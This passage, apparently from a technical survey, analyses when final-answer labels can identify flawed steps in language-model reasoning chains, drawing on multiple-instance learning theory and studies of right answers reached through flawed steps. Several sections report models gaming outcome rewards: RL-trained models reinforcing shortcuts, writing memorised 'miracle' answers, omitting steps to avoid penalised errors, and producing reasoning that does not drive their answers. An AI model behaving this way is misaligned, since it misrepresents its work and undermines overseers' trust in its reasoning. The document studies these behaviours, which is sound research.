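If only prefixes A to D existed, the final answers would determine all four labels. The lowest V among the sound prefixes is 0.05, so γ = 0.05 and M = 19. A cutoff of 1 − γ/2 = 0.975 on c identifies C as the only faulty prefix. A cutoff of 0.5 would also label D faulty, although D is a sound prefix that this model rarely completes correctly.

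Prefixes E and F have the same problem as the fork and the spoon. The model always forgets to carry the 1 when it adds four 24s, so the harmless prefix E never leads to a right answer, and more chains from the same model can't distinguish E from F. Chains from a model that adds correctly would raise V for E and show that E is harmless. But a better model might also recover from the mistake in C, which would violate the first condition.

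A small γ also requires more samples. If the model continues from D eight times, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, and D then looks just like a faulty prefix. Bringing that probability below 5% takes about 60 continuations.

### When learning is hard

Theorem 1 may seem to conflict with a 1998 result by Peter Auer and colleagues, who showed that learning from bags can be computationally intractable when the bags may follow any distribution. As Sabato and Tishby explain, the result concerns axis-parallel rectangles, the kind of rule that Dietterich and colleagues used for musk molecules. An algorithm that learned these rectangles efficiently, as both the bags and the number of measurements grew, could also be used to learn logical formulas in *disjunctive normal form*, such as "(a and b) or (not a and c)". Learning such formulas efficiently in the required sense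 is possible only if the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

Doran and Ray resolve the conflict by looking at how the proof constructs its bags. Each bag represents one assignment of true or false to the variables and contains one instance for each parenthesized part of the formula. An instance is positive if its part is true. Suppose a and b are true and c is false. The first part of the example formula is then true and the second is false, so the bag has a positive and a negative instance. The negative instance occurs in no other bag, so it appears only in a positive bag and γ is 0.

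Other hardness proofs that Doran and Ray examined also rely on negative instances that appear only in positive bags. They conjectured that such instances are the source of multiple instance learning's difficulty. But a positive γ doesn't guarantee an efficient algorithm, because minimizing one-sided disagreement can still be hard.

### Predicting answers without finding faults

Learning to label bags is much easier than learning to label instances. Sabato and Tishby proved that the number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the largest bag, even if instances within a bag depend on each other. They did not try to label instances. In their example of mixed bags, a rule that labels every bag positive is always right but does not identify which instances are positive.

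A good instance classifier produces a good bag classifier. If a rule mislabels 1% of instances and no bag has more than ten, then calling a bag positive whenever the rule finds a positive instance mislabels at most 10% of bags. This follows from a general bound that Doran and Ray proved. The reverse is not guaranteed. In the spoon photographs, a fork detector labels every photograph correctly but mislabels every fork and spoon.

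*Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018), a popular approach, uses a neural network to assign each instance a weight, then classifies the bag from a weighted average of the instances' features. In a positive bag, the positive instances should ideally receive high weights, which would let a user see which instances explain the label.

Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, argue that this hope has no theoretical guarantee. Attention pooling multiplies each instance's features by a weight that depends on the whole bag, so the other instances affect the prediction for that instance. They show that a method of this kind can learn to label bags without learning to label instances. On bags made from images of handwritten digits, the original attention method had an F1 score, averaged over classes, of 0.84 for bags but 0.32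 for instances. (This is the usual F1 based on precision and recall, not the ProcessBench score.) TransMIL, a more elaborate attention method, scored 0.85 for bags and 0.22 for instances.

Jang and Kwon recommend *conjunctive pooling*, which scores each instance from its own features and then applies the weights to the scores. It had a smaller gap, 0.79 for bags and 0.64 for instances. They also state a theorem that this method is learnable for instances in general, but that can't be true without some restriction on the data. If forks and spoons always appear together, the labels are the same whichever one is the target, so no algorithm can tell which it is. A better pooling function can avoid adding to the confusion, but it can't make up for a lack of coverage in the data.

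Jang and Kwon's argument also affects how a process reward model should represent a step. They advise against using information from outside an instance to predict its label. On artificial web-traffic data, they added features from a recurrent neural network, which mix information from different times. A measure of ranking quality fell from 0.68 to 0.52 when these features fed into the instance predictions, but rose to 0.71 when they affected only the attention weights.

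A language model's internal representation of a step similarly depends on the lines before it. Those lines are outside information if the instance is the step alone, but not if the instance is the whole prefix. Jia and colleagues represent each prefix by the model's final-layer activations at the end of the prefix's last step. The model processes text from left to right, so later steps can't affect this representation.

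### Which prefixes count as the same?

Using whole prefixes solves that problem, but long prefixes rarely recur, so coverage is hard to observe. If a prefix has a true success probability of 0.8 but its only continuation in the training set reached a wrong answer, the set contains no right-answer chain to show that the prefix isn't faulty.

If a wrong-answer chain of ten steps shares no prefix with any other chain, its label is consistent with the first error being at any of the ten steps. A thousand such chains allow 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of first-error positions. The prefixes resemble the negative instances in Auer's construction, each of which occurs in only one bag. Unlike in that construction, more continuations could reveal the V of a prefix, but an ordinary training set has only one continuation of each.

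A classifier generalizes across such prefixes by converting each one into numerical features and giving similar scores to prefixes with similar features. Write φ(x) for the features of prefix x. If the classifier has only these features to work with, the quantity it can estimate is

c(z) = Pr(final answer is wrong | φ(x) = z),

which is the average of 1 − V(x) over the prefixes with features z, weighted by how often each occurs. The two conditions must now hold for groups of prefixes. No group may mix sound and faulty prefixes, faulty groups must never lead to right answers, and each sound group must lead to them at least a fraction γ of the time.

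Grouping can show that a prefix is not faulty even if it never leads to a right answer. Prefix E in the table never does, but the model may often reach right answers after writing out other sums, such as 20 + 20 + 20. If the features put all correctly written sums in one group, those successes are evidence that E is not faulty either. The incorrect total in F belongs in a different group, so the classifier can tell the two apart.

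Grouping can also hide an error. Suppose the features record that a line multiplies 8 by 12 but not the result. Prefixes B and C then have identical features. Together they account for 900 chains, of which 720 end in the right answer, so the combined V is 0.8. The classifier therefore labels the whole group correct, including the line "8 × 12 = 80".

Theorem 1 deals with rare prefixes by assuming that the true labeling belongs to a class of rules with limited flexibility. For a linear classifier on 4,000 features, the VC dimension is 4,001. With ε and γ both equal to 0.05, the leading factor d/(εγ) is about 1.6 million, before constants and logarithms. Each example in the theorem comes from a separate chain, and Jia and colleagues' main training set has about 445,000 chains. They also train the language model along with the classifier, which makes the class far more flexible. Training may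 succeed with much less data than this worst-case bound requires, but the theorem doesn't explain why it would.

Jia and colleagues' theorem doesn't fill this gap because it describes the minimum of the expected loss over the full distribution of chains, where every prefix that can occur has a definite V. It doesn't cover how a model trained on a finite sample will score prefixes that appear only once. Those scores depend on which prefixes the model treats as similar, and in a pretrained language model, most of those similarities come from pretraining. If the model's features already separate "8 × 12 = 96" from "8 × 12 = 80," it can learn which kind of line goes with failure from the final answers to many different problems. If they don't, and training doesn't create the distinction, no number of final answers will make the classifier score the two lines differently.

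## How often do chains reach right answers through flawed steps?

Final answers determine which prefixes are faulty only if no faulty prefix leads to a right answer, and language models regularly violate this condition. In ProcessBench, experts found an error in 3.5% of the right-answer chains on grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those on the hardest Olympiad set. Studies of other models report figures across most of that range. Much of the variation comes from differences in problem difficulty, and much of the rest comes from disagreement about what counts as a flaw.

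### How a flawed chain gets there

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts chains with right answers but flawed steps by how they go wrong. The data came from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that the team had trained by reinforcement learning to produce right final answers. The model generated four solutions to each of 170 problems, and four annotators with advanced mathematical training read them. The table below regroups the paper's six categories into four routes and adds two routes that the paper did not count.

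| Route | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that cancel, or a wrong method that happens to work | Strikes out the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| An error that doesn't affect the answer | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |
| A guessed or recalled answer | After some confused algebra, writes the correct x = 1003 with no derivation | 21 |
| A missing case or a gap in the proof | Divides by x without checking that x isn't 0 | 73 |
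| A mistake that the model later corrects | "8 × 12 = 80. No, it's 96." | – |
| A calculation that the model doesn't write down | "Sharing the cookies equally gives 6 each." | – |

More than half of the 131 cases are gaps. Some are unchecked divisions. In others, the model tested a rule for n = 1, 2 and 3 and then declared it true for every n, or made a convenient assumption, such as that a triangle is equilateral, that turned out to fit the problem. Every statement in such a chain may be true, so an annotator who looks only for false statements would pass many of these chains.

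The team calls the guessed or recalled answers *Miracle Steps*. In one solution, the model tried twice to find a pair of functions and failed. It then wrote the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it, checked the case n = 1, and claimed the result held for all n. The team suspected that the model had seen such problems in training and remembered the answers. To test this, they made the model answer without working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the Miracle Steps cases and 63% of the other cases where flawed steps led to a right answer. This fits the memory explanation, but the Miracle Steps answers may also have been easier to guess.

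A model may also work out an answer correctly without writing the work down, so the written chain isn't the reasoning that produced the answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found a mild version of this in a DeepSeek model that writes a long draft before its final solution. Of 69 solutions with right answers to problems from AIME, an American high-school competition, two had an error in the final write-up although the draft was correct. Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without written steps when their base model predicts text more accurately, and that some architecture changes also improve this ability.

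### Why harder problems have higher rates

ProcessBench's annotators followed the same rules for all four problem sets, so the sets can be compared directly. Half of the chains from each set reach the right answer. The annotators found an error in 7 of 200 such chains on GSM8K (3.5%), 94 of 500 on MATH (18.8%), 161 of 500 on OlympiadBench (32.2%) and 259 of 500 on Omni-MATH (51.8%).

Wang, Yang and colleagues saw the same trend when people judged solutions from a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. Solution length doesn't explain the trend. Right-answer solutions with flawed steps were longer than right-answer solutions in general, but they were shorter on average for Omni-MATH problems than for AIME problems, even though the flaw rate was much higher on Omni-MATH.

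Difficulty would raise the rate even if models were no luckier on hard problems. Let s be the probability that a chain is sound, and r the probability that a flawed chain reaches the right answer anyway. If every sound chain gets the right answer, the flawed share of right-answer chains is

(1 − s) × r / (s + (1 − s) × r).

Suppose r, the share of flawed chains that reach the right answer, is 5%. Flawed chains then account for about 0.6% of right answers when 90% of chains are sound, and 31% when only 10% are. Sound chains are rarer on hard problems, so flawed chains produce a larger share of the right answers there.

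The value of r also depends on how easy the answer is to guess. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on final answers, then checked 20 of its right-answer chains per benchmark by hand. Ten were flawed on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, compared with four on AIME 2024 and one on AIME 2025, where the answers are whole numbers. These samples are small, but a language model that checked more chains found a similar pattern, with flaw rates of 45.7%, 15.5% and 10.9%, respectively.

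Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, found both effects in newer models. They looked for invalid shortcuts, such as guessing a formula or searching for a number that fits. Shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems. For the newest version of each model family, the rate was 16.1% on competition problems and 26.3% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level questions. These rates include solutions with wrong answers. Difficulty alone didn't explain the rates. Across all eleven models, the rate was 42% on HLE's mathematics questions but only 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark. Ren and colleagues suggest that formulas, unlike whole numbers, are hard to find by trial and error.

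### What counts as a flaw, and who decides

The strongest recent models still reach right answers through false steps. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave 79 physics questions from HLE to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 chains with right answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step. Physicists annotated about three-quarters of the chains, two language models separately debated every chain, and the lead author combined the results. The physicists' and models' annotations agreed on whether a chain contained an error only 79% of the time, and the lead author had to settle the labels of 16 of the 24 chains with right answers and false steps. The 16% figure is therefore less certain than the sample size alone would suggest.

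Yeadon and colleagues count any false claim as an error, even if it doesn't affect the answer, but they don't count a plausible claim that merely lacks a proof. Wang, Yang and colleagues treat an unjustified jump as a flaw but let annotators ignore minor errors that don't affect the answer. So the chain that finds x = −5 is flawed by the first standard but may pass by the second, and the reverse may be true of a chain that jumps to a correct result without justification.

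Ren and colleagues use another standard, counting a solution as flawed if it avoids the reasoning that the problem was meant to test. By this measure, the flawed share of right answers was 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21.0% for GPT-5.5, 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1. Some of these solutions contain no faulty step. One problem is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied the primes it found until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the match proves that the answer is right.

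A panel of three language models made most of these judgments. Ren and colleagues compared the panel with experts with doctorates on 300 solutions, and the panel agreed with the experts about 75% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts that the experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that their figures are lower bounds, which is true for a sample like theirs, where about 35% of solutions used shortcuts. But at the same error rates, the panel would overcount shortcuts in any sample where fewer than about 30% of solutions used them, because there would be more clean solutions to flag by mistake. The lowest figures in the study may therefore be too high.

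The automatic judge in *Curing "Miracle Steps"*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged too many solutions as flawed. Human reviewers read 403 right-answer solutions from the model trained on final answers and judged 152 (38%) flawed, while Gemini flagged 185 (46%). Wang, Yang and colleagues found that weaker judges (open models and GPT-4o) were poor at detecting flawed solutions with right answers. They also plotted how several Llama and Qwen models represent solutions internally. Right and wrong solutions formed fairly distinct clusters, but flawed solutions with right answers were scattered across both.

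*Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports the average number of defects per chain, not the share of chains that are flawed. A panel of models read solutions to AIME 2026 problems by the model nemotron-3-super and found an average of 0.99 defects per right-answer chain, including 0.17 fatal ones. So at most 17% of those chains contain a fatal defect, and fewer if some contain several. Wrong-answer chains averaged 2.31 fatal defects.

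The choice of problems can also inflate the measured rate. The Miracle Steps team tested stronger models on 32 questions for which their small model had found only flawed solutions. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them through flawed reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them through flawed reasoning. Stronger models evidently also reach right answers through flawed reasoning, but probably do so less often on ordinary questions.

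### How training on final answers changes the rate

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues reported that 3.4% of their best model's solutions to GSM8K problems with right final answers contained reasoning errors, down from a previous best of 14.0%. They found that training on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as training on step labels. To get the reasoning right as well, they needed either step labels or a reward model that imitated them.

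Most reinforcement learning on mathematics now rewards a chain whenever its final answer is right, so a flawed chain that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one. Ding and colleagues tested three models on DAPO-Math, a collection of mathematics problems. Another model, Qwen3-32B, judged 20% to 40% of the chains with right answers to be flawed. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards based on final answers. It solved more problems as training went on, but the share of its right-answer chains that were flawed stayed at about 30%.

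By the formula above, a constant share means that flawed chains became more likely to reach right answers as sound chains became more common. Otherwise, the share would have fallen. Suppose accuracy rose from 20% to 60% while the flawed share stayed at 30%. The probability that a flawed chain reached the right answer would then have risen from 7% to 31%. One would expect this increase if training reinforces shortcuts that work, but it could also mean that the remaining flaws were less serious.

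Ding and colleagues' method, flawed-aware policy optimization (FAPO), uses a second model to find flawed-but-right chains. A sound chain with the right answer gets a reward of 1, a flawed-but-right chain 0, and a wrong-answer chain −1. The training algorithm compares each chain's reward with the average for several attempts at the same problem. If a fraction α of the attempts are sound and β have wrong answers, the average is α − β. A reward of 0 is above this average when wrong-answer chains outnumber sound ones, and below it when sound ones outnumber them. The model can therefore learn from flawed-but-right chains while a problem is still too hard for it, and training discourages them later.

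With FAPO, the share of the 32-billion-parameter model's right answers on AIME 2024 that were reached through flawed steps fell from 15.5% to 7.1%, as judged by Qwen3-32B. Accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.4%. Ding and colleagues also tried rewarding the proportion of steps before the first error, but the model then wrote only the steps it was confident about and skipped the rest, leaving gaps in place of visible errors.

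*Curing "Miracle Steps"* compares two versions of its small model. The team rewarded one for right answers and the other for its score on a rubric, a list of criteria that Gemini wrote for each problem. Gemini judged that the first version produced 175 Miracle Steps and the second 50. The second also had fewer unchecked conditions, such as dividing by something that might be zero (113 versus 232), but more errors that didn't affect the answer (118 versus 67). The team attributes that increase to longer and more detailed solutions. Rewarding the rubric score therefore led to fewer of the worst kinds of flawed chains with right answers, but the comparison doesn't show that training on final answers had made them more common than before.

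Wang, Yang and colleagues offer some evidence that training on final answers makes flawed reasoning more common among solutions with right answers. They compared two 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models on 90 AIME problems, using a reward model to pick the best of 256 solutions to each problem. Among the picked solutions with right answers, 25.9% had flawed reasoning for the model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers, compared with 16.0% for the standard instruction-tuned version. But given the models' accuracies, these percentages correspond to 7 of 27 solutions and 4 of 25, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

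### Mistakes that the model corrects

Reasoning models often try an approach, notice a problem and start again, so their flaw rates depend heavily on how a study treats corrected mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues count a false claim even if the model makes it in an approach it later abandons. Wang, Yang and colleagues accept a solution in which the model finds and fixes its own mistake, and if a model writes a draft first, they judge only the final solution. Ding and colleagues are the strictest, suggesting that a right answer that depends on a long series of corrections could itself count as flawed.

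If retracted steps don't count, the chain "8 × 12 = 80. No, it's 96. Each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6" is sound, and its final-answer label is accurate. Jia and colleagues propose a *reasoning state*, the graph of claims that the model hasn't retracted, which would exclude the claim that 8 × 12 = 80.

To score a chain, one would update the graph after each step, write it out as an ordinary chain without the retracted claims, and run the reward model on the result. A drop in the predicted probability of error would indicate that the step had fixed a mistake, and a rise would indicate that it had introduced one.

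This idea is untested, and building the graph will probably be the difficult part. A line such as "that can't be right" may retract one claim or ten, and a model may start using a new value without mentioning the old one. Final answers don't show which claims are still active, so a person or another model would have to read the chain.

### Sound reasoning marked wrong

The opposite mismatch occurs when a sound chain gets a wrong-answer label. The model may write its answer in a form that the checking program doesn't recognize, or reach its length limit before it gives an answer. Such labels make sound steps look worse than they are, but they don't make any faulty steps look correct.

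If the answer key is wrong, every chain that reaches the true answer is marked wrong, and only chains that reach the key's incorrect answer are marked right. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions from HLE and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, requires a maximum number of loading cycles. The key uses 10⁷, but 10⁶ is equally standard, so a solution that uses 10⁶ is marked wrong even if every step is sound.

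These are counts of questions, but the share of sound chains marked wrong is harder to establish. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of scientific and logical reasoning, excluded solutions that annotators judged sound but whose answers didn't match the reference. These and its other exclusions made up about 15% of the annotated solutions, so at most about 15% were sound solutions marked wrong. In ProcessBench, the corresponding figure was under 1%.

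## What can still be learned when right answers hide flawed steps?

If flawed prefixes never led to right answers, a learner with enough chains could find them by looking for prefixes with V = 0. Because language models regularly break that condition, a realistic theory has to allow flawed prefixes some success. Suppose that, for two constants β and γ:

- V(x) ≤ β for every prefix that contains an error.
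- V(x) ≥ γ for every prefix that does not.

The stricter condition is the case β = 0.

### Ranking prefixes by success probability

If β is less than γ, every flawed prefix has a lower V than every sound one, so ranking prefixes by V separates them perfectly. Estimates of V also work if each is off by less than (γ − β)/2, because flawed prefixes then score below the midpoint of β and γ and sound ones score above it. Doran and Ray proved their ranking theorem for β = 0, but this part of the argument requires only that β be less than γ.

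In the table of solutions to Beth's problem, the flawed prefix ending in "8 × 12 = 80" had V = 0, and the sound opening "Let x be each person's share" had V = 0.05. Suppose a second mistake cancels the first in 3 of the 100 chains that contain "8 × 12 = 80", which raises that prefix to V = 0.03. It still ranks last, and a cutoff of 0.04 still labels everything correctly. But if the errors cancel in 10 of the 100 chains, the flawed prefix has V = 0.10 and ranks above the sound opening, so no cutoff can label both correctly.

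Even when the ranking is perfect, the data don't show where to put the cutoff. With β = 0, it belongs just above zero. With β = 0.03, the prefixes have V of 0.03, 0.05, 0.80 and 0.90, and nothing marks 0.04 as the right cutoff. The widest gap is between 0.05 and 0.80, but a cutoff there would label the sound opening, at 0.05, as faulty.

Doran and Ray's strategy for labeling instances, which treats every member of a negative bag as sound, gets worse with more data. A prefix with V = 0.03 has a 95% chance of reaching at least one right answer in 100 continuations, and one right answer is enough for the strategy to label the prefix sound.

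### Label noise that depends on the class

Statisticians have studied a similar problem in which some training examples are mislabeled and the error rate differs between the two classes. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) gives conditions under which the mislabeled data still determine the true classes. Its motivating example is a detector that must distinguish neutrons from gamma rays, although physicists can't obtain a pure sample of either to train it on.

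For reasoning, the two impure samples are the prefixes of right-answer chains and the prefixes of wrong-answer chains. Let π₀ be the fraction of flawed prefixes in the first sample and π₁ the fraction of sound prefixes in the second. Then

Pr(x | right answer) = (1 − π₀) × Pr(x | sound) + π₀ × Pr(x | flawed),

Pr(x | wrong answer) = (1 − π₁) × Pr(x | flawed) + π₁ × Pr(x | sound).

Blanchard and colleagues require two things:

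- *Limited total noise*: π₀ + π₁ < 1. Otherwise, swapping the names of the classes could fit the data equally well.
- *Mutual irreducibility*: neither true class is a mixture that contains the other. If 10% of sound prefixes looked like a random sample of flawed ones, a learner could move them to the flawed class and still match the data.

If every flawed prefix has V = β and every sound one has V = γ, the first condition means that β < γ. The second condition holds when the learner can tell all prefixes apart, because no prefix is both sound and flawed. If the learner groups prefixes by their features, the second condition requires some groups that are almost entirely sound and others that are almost entirely flawed.

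For example, suppose 30% of prefixes are flawed, with V = 0.2, and the rest are sound, with V = 0.8. If the learner draws one prefix per chain, about 9.7% of those from right-answer chains are flawed and about 36.8% of those from wrong-answer chains are sound. Now take a feature that is four times as common in flawed prefixes as in sound ones. In the labeled data, it is only

(0.632 × 4 + 0.368) ÷ (0.097 × 4 + 0.903) ≈ 2.2

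times as common in wrong-answer chains as in right-answer chains. Blanchard and colleagues prove that noise of this kind shrinks such ratios without changing their order, as long as π₀ + π₁ < 1. The ranking therefore survives, but a cutoff of 4 on the true ratio becomes a cutoff of about 2.2 on the observed one. To make that conversion, the learner has to know π₀ and π₁.

Under these assumptions, the learner can find both γ and β, so the data determine the cutoff. Groups that contain only sound prefixes have the highest V in the data, which is γ, and groups that contain only flawed prefixes have the lowest, which is β.

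This works because the noise is assumed to depend only on the class, which makes all flawed prefixes equally likely to lead to a right answer. Real flaws vary too much for this assumption to hold. A multiplication error may cancel out 3% of the time, while failing to check an irrelevant case may still lead to the right answer 80% of the time. The highest and lowest values of V then belong to the most and least successful prefixes, and the boundary between sound and flawed prefixes could be anywhere in between.

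### Two worlds with the same data

An example shows that the missing cutoff is a limit of the data, which no cleverer algorithm could overcome. Consider the problem "Find the largest natural number x for which x³ + 12x = 7x²." The answer is 4. Some mathematicians count 0 as a natural number and others start at 1. In World 1, the problem's author includes 0, and in World 2 the author doesn't. Suppose the same model writes the same chains with the same probabilities in both worlds, and that its first lines have these (invented) success probabilities:

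| First line | V | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Factor out x: x(x² − 7x + 12) = 0" | 0.9 | sound | sound |
| "Divide by x: x² + 12 = 7x" | 0.8 | flawed | sound |
| "Divide by x: x² + 12x = 7x" | 0.1 | flawed | flawed |

In World 1, x could be 0, so the second line skips a case the solution needs to consider. In World 2, x can't be 0, so the division is valid. The skipped case never affects the answer, because 4 is larger than 0. Chains and final answers therefore have the same distribution in both worlds.

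A learner that receives only chains and final answers has to treat the two worlds alike. If it labels the second line flawed with probability q, it is wrong with probability q in World 2 and 1 − q in World 1. At least one of these error probabilities is 50% or more, however many chains the learner collects. Assuming β < γ doesn't help, because this is true in both World 1 (β = 0.8, γ = 0.9) and World 2 (β = 0.1, γ = 0.8). Ranking the lines by V is still correct in both worlds.

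Information from elsewhere would settle the matter. Assuming that flawed prefixes never succeed more than half the time would rule out World 1, as would defining "natural number" to exclude 0. A few human labels for steps of this kind would also settle it.

Different problems might also help. If some asked for the *smallest* natural number that solves the equation, the answer would be 0 in World 1 and 3 in World 2, and chains that divide by x would usually fail in World 1. The learner could then tell the worlds apart, provided it recognized the division as the same kind of step in both sets of problems. Final answers can expose a skipped case only if skipping it sometimes changes the answer.

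### How much one right answer shows

A learner that somehow knows the success probabilities of sound and flawed prefixes can use Bayes' rule to weigh each final answer. One right answer multiplies the odds that a prefix is sound by

Pr(right answer | sound) ÷ Pr(right answer | flawed).

If V is 0.8 for sound prefixes and 0.2 for flawed ones, this ratio is 4, and one right answer raises a 50% probability that a prefix is sound to 80%. If V is instead 0.7 for flawed prefixes, the ratio is about 1.14, and the probability rises only to about 53%.

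Wrong answers lower the odds, multiplying them by 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 in the first case and by 0.2 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 0.67 in the second. A wrong answer is therefore stronger evidence than a right one when flawed reasoning usually reaches the right answer.

These ratios also determine how many continuations the learner needs. A learner that starts from even odds has to multiply them by 19 to become 95% confident that a sound prefix is sound. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios over right and wrong answers gives a rough estimate of 4 continuations in the first case and 114 in the second. Most prefixes in an ordinary training set have only one continuation.

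### Easy and hard problems

A single cutoff can fail even when V separates sound and flawed prefixes within every problem. On an easy problem, a model might succeed from a sound prefix 95% of the time and from a flawed one 60% of the time, because it often corrects the mistake. On a hard problem, those rates might be 10% and 1%. The cutoff would have to be above 60% to catch the easy problem's flawed prefix, but no higher than 10% to pass the hard problem's sound one. Ranking all four prefixes by V also fails, because the easy problem's flawed prefix ranks above the hard problem's sound one.

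*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* emphasizes that V also depends on which model continues the chain. A cutoff that suits one model may therefore be wrong for another.

Comparing V before and after each step removes much of the effect of difficulty, but a sound step can still lower V. V before a step is the average of V over all the steps the model might write next, weighted by their probabilities. If some steps raise V, others must lower it, even when all are sound. Suppose V is 0.6 and the model is equally likely to choose a short method, from which it succeeds 80% of the time, or a long but valid one, from which it succeeds 40% of the time. Choosing the long method lowers V by 0.2 without introducing a mistake. A learner would still need to know how large a drop indicates an error.

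### Do rewards for right answers favor sound reasoning?

Training may improve a model's reasoning without the cutoff needed to find a faulty step. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model for right final answers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that RLVR teaches sound reasoning even though the program never checks the steps. Their main assumption, which they call *logical coherence*, is that sound chains reach right answers more often than flawed ones do. This resembles β < γ but is weaker, because it compares averages over whole chains and allows particular kinds of flawed chain to succeed very often.

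Their proof concerns a training algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of chains, and each gets a reward of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm computes each chain's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the chain's reward and dividing by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards. Training makes chains with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

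Let s be the share of chains that are sound, u the probability that a sound chain reaches the right answer, and r the probability that a flawed one does. In a large group, the average reward is su + (1 − s)r, which gives

average advantage of sound chains = (1 − s)(u − r)/σ,

average advantage of flawed chains = −s(u − r)/σ.

If sound chains reach the right answer more often than flawed ones (u > r), the average advantage is positive for sound chains and negative for flawed ones. For example, when 20% of chains are sound (s = 0.2), u = 0.9 and r = 0.1, the average advantages are +1.46 and −0.36. Wen and colleagues conclude that training steadily increases the share of sound chains.

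The difference u − r plays the same role as the reliability of an answer checker in research on noisy rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. If it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, the model learns, although noise slows it down. If it accepts both equally often, the model learns nothing, and if it accepts wrong answers more often, performance collapses. Here the final answer is the checker, used to test whether the reasoning is sound. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, likewise counts a right answer from flawed steps as a false positive if the reward is supposed to reflect valid reasoning.

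The weakness of Wen and colleagues' argument is that it averages over all flawed chains. Suppose 10% of all chains in the example use a flawed shortcut that works 80% of the time, and another 70% are flawed and always fail. The average r for flawed chains is still 0.1. But the shortcut's advantage is +1.23, nearly as high as sound reasoning's, while the failing chains' advantage is −0.59. Training therefore makes the shortcut more common at first, along with sound reasoning. It discourages the shortcut only after the average reward passes 0.8, and would never do so if the shortcut worked as often as sound reasoning.

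As the failing chains disappear, the shortcut accounts for a larger share of the remaining flawed chains, so r rises toward 0.8. Wen and colleagues expect r to fall during training, which would strengthen the preference for sound reasoning, but their theorem doesn't prove that it will. They acknowledge that a model may have learned incorrect habits that happen to produce right answers, and that training could reinforce them.

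#### Evidence from training

Wen and colleagues' main evidence comes from a new way of scoring models. The usual score, *Pass@K*, is the probability that at least one of K attempts reaches the right answer. Earlier work had found that models trained with RLVR do better than their base models when K is small but often do worse when K is large, which suggested that training mainly helps a model find solutions it could already produce. The new score, *CoT-Pass@K*, counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct.

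They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each chain several times. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the base model caught up in Pass@K as K grew, but the trained model stayed ahead in CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. The benefit was less clear on two easier collections, MATH-500 and AMC23, and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

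They also repeated the training and tracked the share of right-answer chains that the judge considered sound. This share rose from the earliest training steps, on both easy and hard training questions. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most easy questions correctly almost every time, the judge still found flaws in a substantial fraction of the chains.

These results support the claim that RLVR can increase the share of sound reasoning, but they rely heavily on the judge. Wen and colleagues checked some of its decisions by hand on the hardest problems, but the judge is a small model and may miss subtle flaws in fluent solutions. Ding and colleagues used a larger judge and trained a smaller model. They found that the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30% while accuracy rose. The two studies differ in too many ways to show whether the trained model or the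 judge explains the disagreement.

Ding and colleagues also tried giving chains that reached right answers through flawed steps the same negative reward as chains with wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at first but reached clearly higher accuracy on AIME 2024. This fits the shortcut example, in which flawed chains help the model find right answers early in training but later compete with sound ones. It also suggests that training on final answers alone had not removed the harmful shortcuts.

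Logical coherence could also fail because the model may not use its written reasoning. If the model's answer is already fixed, correct steps don't make that answer more likely to be right. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting off a model's reasoning at different points and making it answer. If the predicted answer hardly changed, the missing reasoning had little influence. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on 40 kinds of puzzle, and the reasoning's influence decreased on 19 of them.

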